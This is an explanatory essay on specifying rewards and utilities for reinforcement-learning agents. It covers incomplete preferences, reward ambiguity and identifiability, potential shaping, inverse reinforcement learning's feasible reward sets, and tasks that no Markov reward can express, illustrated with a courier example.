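# Specifying Reward and Utility for Learned Agents: One Target or a Set of Them

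## Rewards, utilities and three ways a target can fail to be unique

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself to collect a higher total in future. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe choosing these numbers by hand as an iterative process of picking values, watching the resulting behaviour and changing them again, since the behaviour is highly sensitive to mistakes in the numbers. Many developers now instead show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a scoring rule to the answers. This method has had successes in robotics and with large language models.

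Either way, the developer usually assumes that there is one correct scoring rule to write down or recover. That assumption can fail in three ways, which call for different responses. Two rules may differ only in their units, which is harmless. The available evidence may fit several rules that would lead to quite different behaviour. Or no single rule may capture the wishes of the person the agent should serve, in which case more evidence will not help.

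### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is the *agent*. At each moment the agent is in some *state*, which describes its situation. A delivery robot's state could be where it is, what it carries and how late it is. In each state the agent can take certain *actions*, such as turning left or slowing down, and the action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each available action in every state.

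The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a step as the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches, so the reward is R(s, a, s′). A *trajectory* is a full sequence of alternating states and actions.

*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. The designer picks a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum:

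G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The world and the policy may both involve chance, so the same policy can produce different trajectories. Training therefore aims for a high *expected* return, which is the average return over those trajectories. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and more than one policy can be optimal. If two streets are equally quick, a robot rewarded for speed can take either, so even a single, perfectly known reward function may not determine what the agent does.

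### From preferences to a utility function

Expected return puts a number on every gamble over trajectories. Why should anyone's wishes take that form? The classical answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns a person's preferences over *lotteries*, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

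- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the first and the third is exactly as good as the second.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N, whatever N is.

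A person satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. She doesn't have to calculate anything or know that the function exists.

*Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, derives utilities from a person's preferences among three holidays. She ranks Amsterdam last, Bangkok second and Cardiff first. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she finds the two equally good. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. The second scale is four times the first, plus one, and it represents her preferences just as well.

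In general, the theorem yields a utility function that is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. A ranking alone is too weak to guide choices under risk. The same encyclopedia entry compares an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

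Skalse and colleagues connect the theorem to reinforcement learning by treating the return as a utility function over whole trajectories. If a person satisfies the axioms, a designer would then hope to find a single utility function, up to scale and shift, that explains the person's answers.

### The doubtful axiom

The game theorist Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops the first axiom, completeness. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, quote a passage in which he calls it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms. Real people break each of the axioms at times, but the others are at least attractive as ideals. Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal.

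Declining to rank two things is much less obviously a mistake than violating transitivity. Someone with circular preferences will swap A for B, B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, which leaves her where she began but poorer. Aumann imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but prefers the gamble when the odds are reversed. She may well be unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch. The holiday construction needs that number, because without it cocoa has no single place on the scale.

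Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two things she prefers nor call them equally desirable. Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between two treatments, one promising 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life and the other 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but a patient who chooses on that basis has already accepted the rate of exchange between length and quality of life that she was unsure about.

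One quick defence of completeness is that preference is nothing more than choice behaviour, and people always have to choose something, so preferences are complete by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this view with economists, and reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard preference as a judgement that explains choice. For anyone who trains agents, a data set full of definite choices is poor evidence of definite preferences, because the completeness may come from the questionnaire. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that people who compare language models' answers usually have to pick one of the two and cannot report that they are unable to choose. Someone who is unable to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow,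 and the system that learns from her will then model her as irrational. Where people can decline, developers commonly discard the comparisons they decline, according to Drago and colleagues.

Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, accept a weaker requirement that is easier to defend. A person's preferences may have gaps, as long as the gaps can be filled without breaking the other rules. There are usually many such ways to fill them, and each yields its own utility function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that a set of utility functions can represent the incomplete preferences themselves.

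### A courier with two aims

Suppose a firm is training a delivery agent, and the dispatcher who judges it cares about two things, speed and careful handling of the parcels. She is considering four plans.

| Plan | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 0 |
| Fast-minus | 3 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 4 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The dispatcher has no exchange rate between the two columns. She prefers one plan to another when it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. So she prefers Fast to Fast-minus, which is slower and no gentler. She has no preference between Careful and either of these plans, or between Middle and any of the other three.

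Having no preference between two options is different from finding them equally good. If Fast and Careful were equally good, anything worse than Fast would also be worse than Careful. Fast-minus is worse than Fast, so the dispatcher would have to prefer Careful to Fast-minus, and she does not. Fast and Careful are therefore *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Karni and Vierø build this distinction into their definitions, under which two options are indifferent only if whatever beats one also beats the other. Fast beats Fast-minus but does not beat Careful, so Fast-minus and Careful are not indifferent.

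Philosophers call this reasoning the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces its use for preferences to Leonard Savage and R. Duncan Luce in the 1950s, and Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa. In Joseph Raz's later version, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and slightly improving the legal career does not make it seem better than the musical one.

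Some philosophers reject this conclusion and hold that one career is better, or that the two are equal, but the chooser does not know which. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. On their view, one of these ordinary relations holds, but it is indeterminate which. Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better or worse than the other and that they are not equal, but argues that they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par".

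Explaining the gap by ignorance makes the most difference to the design of a training target. If the dispatcher has a hidden ranking of Fast and Careful, the designer has to discover it, and better questions might reveal it. On Broome's view there is no determinate ranking to discover, and on Chang's the two plans are still neither ranked nor equal. On either view, a designer who picks one exchange rate adds something that the dispatcher's judgements did not contain. The courier example assumes that the dispatcher's gap remains when she knows everything relevant about the plans.

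### Three kinds of non-uniqueness, and a lookalike

In the first case, a designer scores the courier by speed alone, and a colleague doubles those scores. Both sets of scores rank all plans, and all gambles between plans, in the same order. These are *equivalent rewards*, and the designer can use either. Skalse and colleagues observe that there is often no need to identify a reward function uniquely, because all the candidates may lead to the same result in a given application.

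Whether two sets of scores are equivalent depends on the application. Suppose the colleague raises Fast from 4 to 40 and leaves the other speed scores alone. Fast is still the best plan, so the change makes no difference to someone who only wants the best plan. But suppose the road closes, and the agent must choose between Fast-minus for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of Fast and a 90 per cent chance of Careful. Fast-minus is worth 3 under both sets of scores. The gamble is worth 0.4 under the original scores and 4 under the new ones, so the change makes it the better choice.

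*Reward ambiguity* is a lack of evidence about which reward is correct. Suppose a different dispatcher does have a definite rate of exchange between speed and care, but the designer has asked her only to choose between Fast and Fast-minus, and she chose Fast every time. Her answers fit a reward for speed alone. They also fit a reward that counts speed for a quarter and care for three quarters, which gives Fast 1, Fast-minus 0.75, Middle 1.5 and Careful 3. An agent trained on the first reward will choose Fast, and an agent trained on the second will choose Careful. Repeating the question would not distinguish the two rewards, but asking her once to choose between Fast and Careful would, if she answers reliably. Skalse and colleagues make the general point about data of a given type. For example, if two reward functions lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations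 can distinguish them.

The original dispatcher has already compared every pair of plans, so no evidence is missing. She reported that neither Fast nor Careful is better and that they are not equal. No single utility function can represent her preferences. It would have to rank Fast above Fast-minus, so it could rank Careful equal to at most one of them and would have to rank it strictly above or below the other. She has no strict preference between Careful and either of those plans. A *utility set* with two members, speed and care, does represent her preferences, under the rule that she prefers one plan to another when neither function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher.

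In both of the last two cases, the designer ends up with a list of functions. Under reward ambiguity, one function is right (up to equivalence) and the others are errors, and further questions shorten the list. In a utility set, all the functions together make up the preference, so a designer who removes one specifies a different preference from the dispatcher's. Real data can mix the two cases. Drago and colleagues note that a person may call two options incomparable because the question was ambiguous or the information incomplete, or because she sees a real conflict between objectives. They add that practical methods do not separate these reasons.

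Disagreement between people can look like incompleteness. Suppose two customers replace the dispatcher, a pharmacy that cares only about speed and a glass dealer who cares only about careful handling. Each has complete preferences, but their pooled answers are split evenly between Fast and Careful. If the designer counts one plan as better only when neither customer objects and at least one gains, the resulting ranking matches the dispatcher's incomplete ranking on every pair of plans.

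The designer can look for the difference by recording who gave each answer. The pharmacy will choose Fast every time, whereas a single person forced to choose between incomparable plans may waver. The remedies also differ. The firm can send the pharmacy's parcels by Fast and the glass by Careful, but this doesn't help a single dispatcher with one parcel.

The designer also cannot just add the customers' utilities together. The vNM theorem fixes each person's scale only up to a positive multiple and a shift, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, without further assumptions, these numbers cannot be used to compare utilities between people. If both customers use the scores in the table, Fast and Careful tie at 4. Multiplying the pharmacy's scores by ten does not change its preferences, but it makes Fast win by 40 to 4.

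### The target and the training signal

Learning algorithms improve a policy by many small updates, and an update commonly uses a single number to score how well the agent did. This number is the *training signal*. The *target* is what the designer wants the whole process to aim at, and it may be one utility function, a set of them, or a set of acceptable policies. A designer can therefore use a single number in each update without having a single utility function in mind. For example, the courier's designer could score one practice run for speed and the next for care. Each run would yield one number, but the numbers would not all come from a single utility function.

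But alternating alone is not enough to preserve the set. Suppose one policy receives speed scores on half its updates and care scores on the other half, with nothing to indicate which is in force. Expected return is linear in the reward, so on average the updates push the policy towards a high value of half speed plus half care. This is a single utility function again, with an exchange rate the dispatcher never gave. To avoid this, the designer can give the policy the current weighting as an input, so it learns to behave differently under different weightings, or can train separate policies and keep more than one. Keeping several policies is close to the usual aim of multi-objective reinforcement learning, which Drago and colleagues describe as recovering a set of behaviours that no other behaviour dominates. Among the courier's four plans as they stand, that set contains Fast, Careful and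 Middle, and excludes only Fast-minus.

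## When different reward functions set the same target

When a designer learns a reward function from data, many candidates usually fit equally well. If they all lead to the same policy, the designer can pick any of them. Skalse and colleagues built a framework for checking whether they do.

They treat a data source as a function f, which takes the true reward function and produces the data, such as an expert's behaviour or a ranking of trajectories. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no learner can tell R₁ from R₂, even with unlimited data. The data source therefore sorts all reward functions into groups whose members look identical. An intended use is also a function, g, which takes a reward function and produces what the designer wants from it, such as an optimal policy. This sorts the reward functions into groups as well, and any member of a group serves the designer equally well. The ambiguity is harmless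 when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, each group of the data source must fit inside a single group of the use.

For example, with the courier's two sets of speed scores, knowing only that Fast is best is enough to choose a plan but not to choose between gambles.

Further processing does not remove the ambiguity. If a learner first reduces the data to an intermediate quantity, everything it computes from that quantity is at least as ambiguous about the reward function.

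### Changes that preserve the order of policies

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing that matters. A less obvious harmless change is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with zero for any state where the task ends. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

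At each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves.

Suppose a courier can reach the goal through L or M, and the discount factor is 0.9. The route through L gives rewards of 0 and then 10, and the route through M gives rewards of 0 and then 8. The potentials are 2 at the start, 5 at L, −5 at M and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Old reward | Shaping term | New reward |
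|---|---|---|---|
| Start to L | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| L to goal | 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| Start to M | 0 | 0.9 × (−5) − 2 = −6.5 | −6.5 |
| M to goal | 8 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 13 |

Under the old rewards, the returns are 0.9 × 10 = 9 via L and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 via M. Under the new rewards, they are 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 and −6.5 + 0.9 × 13 = 5.2. Both fall by 2, the potential of the start, so L is still better by 1.8. The potentials along the way cancel. For example, the courier gains 0.9 × 5 on entering L and loses 5 on leaving it one step later, which is also 0.9 × 5 after discounting.

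Single-step rewards are a poor guide to what a reward function favours, and returns are a better one. Someone who read only the new step rewards might conclude that the designer dislikes M and cares most about the last step from M to the goal, but neither is true of the original rewards.

The condition that the potential is zero where the task ends is easy to overlook. Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because it is a case of potential shaping. But if the task ends, a bonus of 5 per step favours longer routes and can change which route is best.

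Another harmless change is possible when an action's outcome is random. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the reward depends on which state the agent reaches. Rewards of 2 and 0 average 1, and so do rewards of 0 and 2, so swapping them doesn't change any policy's expected return. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves these averages *S′-redistribution*, or redistribution for short, where S′ is the next state.

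A designer who wants to preserve the ranking of all policies can make only these changes. For a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

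A designer who needs only the optimal policies can tolerate more differences between reward functions. Suppose the courier has a third route, via N. One reward function gives returns of 9, 7 and 0 for the routes via L, M and N, and another gives 9, 0 and 7. The route via L is best under both. But training often stops short of the optimum, and an agent that learns only the second-best route would go via M under the first function and via N under the second. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies.

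### What each kind of data reveals

People rarely behave optimally, so many methods assume that they are *noisily rational*, meaning that they can take any action but take better actions more often. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's *advantage*, its expected return minus that of the best action in the same state, and β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions.

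Comparisons get a similar treatment. If a person compares the two routes, the model gives the probability that she picks L as

exp(βG_L) / (exp(βG_L) + exp(βG_M)),

where G_L and G_M are the returns. With β = 1 and returns of 9 and 7.2, she picks L about 86 per cent of the time. The shaped returns of 7 and 5.2 give the same 86 per cent, since only the difference counts.

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data from one fixed environment, assuming a correct model of the person and a known β.

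| Data | What the learner can recover | What remains open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that includes every optimal action | Which actions are best in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Noisily rational behaviour | How much worse each action is than the best one | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
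| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | The exact difference between any two returns | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | The order of the returns | Everything that noisy comparisons leave open, plus scale, and in some environments more | Not always |

A person who makes mistakes reveals more about her rewards than one who makes none. The logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in returns, so the learner can infer a difference of 1.8 from her choosing L 86 per cent of the time. A person who never errs picks L every time, whether it is better by 1.8 or by 0.01.

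The lost information matters when the world involves chance, since a ranking of outcomes alone does not determine which gamble is better. Suppose three outcomes have returns of 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function and 0, 9 and 10 under another. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes cannot distinguish the two functions. But an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes has an expected return of 5, so it is better than the middle outcome under the first function and worse under the second. Asking the person to compare gambles would distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons determine the reward function except for its scale, potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards on unreachable steps.

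The advantage of noisy answers depends heavily on the form of the noise. Suppose a person is inattentive and picks the worse option 14 per cent of the time, whatever the options are. A learner that uses the formula will infer a difference of about 1.8 for every pair. Even when the noise fits the formula, large differences are hard to measure. With β = 1, a person choosing between returns of 9 and 0 errs about once in 8,100 comparisons, so a learner with a few hundred answers will probably see no errors. In real human comparisons, neither the noise nor the sample is ideal, so fitting scores to them is harder than the table suggests.

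Combining two data sources helps when each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. For example, a record of each action's expected return rules out potential shaping but not redistribution, while a record of each full trajectory's return rules out redistribution but only some shaping. Together they leave less ambiguity than either does alone. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. Data from several environments looks more promising.

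### Taking a learned reward to a new environment

All the favourable entries in the table assume that the agent will act in the environment that produced the data. In the earlier example, an action leads to two states with equal probability. A learner cannot tell rewards of (2, 0) from rewards of (0, 2) by watching behaviour, because both average 1. When the environment changes so that the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the averages become 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If a safe alternative gives a reward of 1, the agent should now take the risky action under the first reward function and avoid it under the second.

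Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. If an environment's transition probabilities change, we can choose any number for each action whose probabilities differ, and some redistribution of the true reward function in the old environment will give those actions exactly the chosen average rewards in the new one. Data that cannot rule out these redistributions therefore does not constrain the average reward of those actions after the change.

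The proof amounts to solving two equations for each action. If an action has two possible next states with rewards x and y, keeping its average reward at 1 in the old environment requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, and making the average 100 in the new environment requires 0.9x + 0.1y = 100. The solution is x = 124.75 and y = −122.75. A solution exists whenever the two environments' probabilities differ, however slightly.

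The rewards required become more extreme as the new odds get closer to the old ones. If the odds shift only from 50:50 to 51:49, an average of 100 requires rewards of 4,951 and −4,949. A designer who knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10 can rule that out, and the new average must then lie between 0.82 and 1.18. A limit on the size of rewards can therefore restore a useful guarantee for small changes, provided the data fixes the scale of the rewards. Optimal behaviour does not fix the scale, so a limit helps less when the designer has only that kind of data.

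The theorem also applies only when the reward can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, it can't be redistributed across next states, and this particular ambiguity disappears. Researchers often write rewards in this simpler form, and any task can be described equivalently that way by adding extra states. But the learner may have no data about those states. If a dispatcher cares whether a parcel arrives broken after a bumpy ride, her reward depends on the next state, and a designer who assumes it doesn't may get the reward wrong.

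Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, even in a deterministic environment. Skalse and Abate prove that data that cannot rule out potential shaping cannot guarantee the right optimal policy under a different discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. In the example of the two routes, set the potential of L to −50 and that of every other state to 0. The route via L then gives rewards of −45 and 60, and the route via M still gives 0 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 9 and 7.2, as before. With 0.8, they are 3 and 6.4, so M appears better, although the original rewards give returns of 8 and 6.4, which favor L.

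These theorems describe which reward functions fit the data, but not which one a given learning algorithm will find or how a neural network trained on that function will behave after the change.

### Returning the whole set

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover a reward function from demonstrations. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe three ways of dealing with its ambiguity. Some researchers use a rule of thumb to pick one candidate, such as the reward under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Others collect extra information, such as demonstrations in several environments. More recently, some have had the algorithm return the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal.

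Keeping the whole set postpones the choice of a reward function while making clear that the choice remains. In most problems, though, the set is infinite, so no program can list all its members. It always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it.

Learning the set can also require an enormous number of observations, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility*. Their proof can be retold with street corners. An expert turns left or right at each corner, and the only rewards considered pay the same amount θ for every left turn and nothing for a right turn. If the expert always turns left, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If she turns right at just one corner, only θ = 0 is feasible, because a positive θ makes that right turn a mistake and a negative θ makes all the left turns mistakes. A learner that has skipped one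 corner cannot know which set is correct. With a million corners, it may need a million observations, even though ordinary reinforcement learning can handle large environments with this kind of simple structure. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that these problems reduce the feasible set to "a mere theoretical tool".

The example also suggests that the definition is too strict. With a million equally likely corners and θ = 1, the single right turn lowers the expert's average reward by one millionth, but the feasible set still excludes θ = 1.

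Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one. For each candidate reward function, they measure how far the expert's policy falls short of the best policy. This shortfall is the expert's *regret*, and the smaller it is, the more compatible the candidate is with the demonstrations. In their example, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and always eats the muffin.

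| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Regret of eating the muffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Nearly right | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The feasible set rejects both of the wrong candidates. The graded measure separates a near miss from a reversal.

The CATY-IRL algorithm tests one candidate reward function at a time, so it never has to list an infinite set. It explores the environment to estimate the best return possible under the candidate, uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's return, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold. In environments with a suitable linear structure, the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features that describe the environment, not on the number of states. The 2024 paper proves this guarantee mathematically but contains no experiments, and it acknowledges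 that the linear assumption is too strong for many real applications.

However, low regret is weak evidence that a candidate is right. Lazzati and colleagues offer another candidate, which gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1. Its regret is also 0.01, yet it wrongly rates the soup far above the cake. The expert never chose between cake and soup, so her behaviour cannot reveal the error. Lazzati and colleagues state that their method cannot identify the true reward any better than the feasible set can.

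Regret also depends on the reward's scale. Dividing the reversed reward by 200 gives an equivalent reward function, but its regret drops from 2 to 0.01. A designer who wants to compare candidates by regret should first put them on a common scale.

The 2025 paper extends the approach to experts who make mistakes. If the designer knows that the expert's regret under her true reward lies between two limits, the set should contain the reward functions under which her regret stays in that range. A lower limit above zero usefully excludes the all-zero reward, under which nobody can make a mistake. But the designer cannot get the limits from the demonstrations alone.

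### Goals and mistakes

Suppose someone eats a muffin every morning. She may like muffins and choose well, hate them and reliably pick what she likes least, or have no preference and eat them out of habit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that all behavior is ambiguous in this way.

They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy. Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because any policy can be produced from any reward function by a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy.

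More observation does not solve the problem, which remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. Whatever policy an agent follows in trying to serve that person, some reward function consistent with everything it has seen makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists face countless theories that fit their data, and they do not usually give up. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward that together explain a policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd explanations come close to this minimum,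 since a short program can build each of them from the policy:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner always outputs this policy.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does, and her planner greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does, and her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior has to distinguish the actions that serve her goals from those that are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this extra information to make it more complex than an explanation that doesn't. Simplicity also fails to separate the sensible explanation from one in which the person has exactly the opposite goals and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives, because reversing both adds only a few characters to the program that encodes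 the explanation.

The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the argument about behaviour. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call their results semi-formal and restrict them to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily. However, designing a language to favour the right explanation would require already knowing which explanation is right.

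Their own remedy is to add what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the person's goals or planner that observation cannot establish. People evidently make such assumptions all the time, since they judge one another to be irrational and often agree about who is. Noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often, is one example. It rules out the muffin hater who always picks what she likes least. Asking her what she likes still requires an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour, and the listener has to assume that it reflects her preferences.

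### When the assumption is wrong

Simple assumptions about people are never exactly true, so it matters how much error is tolerable. Skalse and Abate studied this for the standard models by asking what happens when a learner assumes one relation between reward and behaviour but the person's behaviour follows another.

A learner that assumes people act optimally loses its guarantee if they deviate from optimal behavior at all. Assuming noisy rationality is more robust: if the designer needs only the optimal policies, the person needs to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The learner infers each action's advantage from how often the person takes it, so the most frequent actions get the highest advantage, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes.

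The order of all policies is much easier to get wrong. The learner is sure to recover it only if its sole error is in β, the person's reliability. Suppose a person picks the muffin 60 per cent of the time, the cake 30 per cent and the soup 10 per cent. With β = 1, the learner infers that the muffin is better than the cake by 0.69 and the cake better than the soup by 1.10. If her mistakes follow some other pattern, the true differences might be 1 and 0.1. The muffin is best under both sets of rewards, but the cake is better than an even gamble between muffin and soup under the inferred rewards and worse under the true ones.

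Errors about the environment or the discount factor are worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions in a way that ignores scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. The distance runs from 0, when two functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function instead of the other loses little reward. They show that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the transition probabilities or the discount factor, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the true one. Psychologists have found that people often discount in a way that no single discount factor describes, so a learner that assumes one will usually be somewhat wrong.

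These are worst cases, and some may be rare. Skalse and Abate prove that tiny errors in observed behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on people being almost indifferent between all their options. If someone picks a muffin over a cake 50.1 per cent of the time, a slight misreading can reverse their apparent preference. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such nearly flat reward functions, which seem unlikely in practice. But they also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced those errors.

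## What a hand-written reward can and cannot specify

A designer who knows exactly what she wants can write a reward function herself instead of inferring one from someone's behaviour. To do so, she has to express the task as a number for each step the agent takes, and some tasks cannot be expressed exactly in that form.

The main obstacle is that the reward for a step can depend only on that step. Researchers call such a reward *Markov*. Earlier events affect the reward only if the current state records them.

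### Three ways to describe a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice first describes the task in her own terms and then looks for a reward function that conveys it to Bob. Her description can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice sorts the policies into good and bad.
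- A partial order on policies. She might call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- A partial order on trajectories of a fixed length. She might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

A reward function expresses the task if the expected returns meet every condition in Alice's description.

"Acceptable" has two readings. On the strict reading, all acceptable policies are optimal and no others are, so Bob has no reason to favour one acceptable policy over another. On the looser reading, acceptable policies can have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. A reward can express more tasks on the looser reading, but Bob has less freedom, because he will aim for whichever acceptable policy has the highest return.

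A reward function also cannot preserve the gaps in a partial order, because it ranks or ties every pair of policies. Alice's conditions cover only the pairs she has ranked. In the courier example, the dispatcher ranks Fast above Fast-minus and leaves every other pair unranked. A reward for speed alone meets her one condition, so it counts as expressing her order, but it also ranks Fast above Careful, which she did not.

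### A round trip with no matching reward

For each of the three kinds of description, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, which a courier's round trip illustrates. The courier travels from a depot to a shop and back, taking the river road or the hill road each way. The firm wants the courier to inspect both roads, so it should go by one and return by the other. The state records only whether the courier is at the depot or at the shop.

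| Way out | Way back | Inspects both roads | Return at −1 per hill stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | River | No | 0 |
| River | Hill | Yes | −1 |
| Hill | River | Yes | −1 |
| Hill | Hill | No | −2 |

Going out by the river and back by the hill must score more than taking the river both ways. These policies differ only on the way back, so the reward for returning by the hill must be higher than the reward for returning by the river. But going out by the hill and back by the river must also score more than taking the hill both ways, so the reward for returning by the river must be higher. No reward function can satisfy both conditions, even on the looser reading of "acceptable".

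Now suppose the hill road is fragile and the firm wants the courier to use it at most once per trip. Three of the four policies are acceptable, and a reward of −1 per hill stretch ranks all three above the fourth, which meets the looser reading. The strict reading still cannot be met, because if those three policies are all optimal, then each road is optimal in each direction, and so taking the hill both ways is optimal too. An agent trained on the −1 reward will also learn to avoid the hill road entirely, although the firm would accept one hill stretch just as readily.

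The first task becomes easy if the state also records which road the courier took on the way out. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for taking the other road back. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Abel's group later resolved its own example by extending the state this way. However, the amount to remember can grow quickly. If the courier chooses between two roads on each of twenty stretches, there are more than a million possible histories, and a learner will see few of them more than once.

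### A free choice in every state

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact condition for the strict reading. A set of policies is the optimal set of some reward function if and only if we can choose one or more permitted actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies that take only permitted actions. The actions permitted in one state therefore cannot depend on what the agent does in other states.

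One half of the proof is a recipe: pay 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others. For the other half, note that all optimal policies achieve the same best return from any given state. If one optimal policy takes an action there, another can switch to that action without loss. Any combination of optimal policies' actions is therefore optimal too. (Here a policy counts as optimal only if it acts optimally from every state, including those it never visits.)

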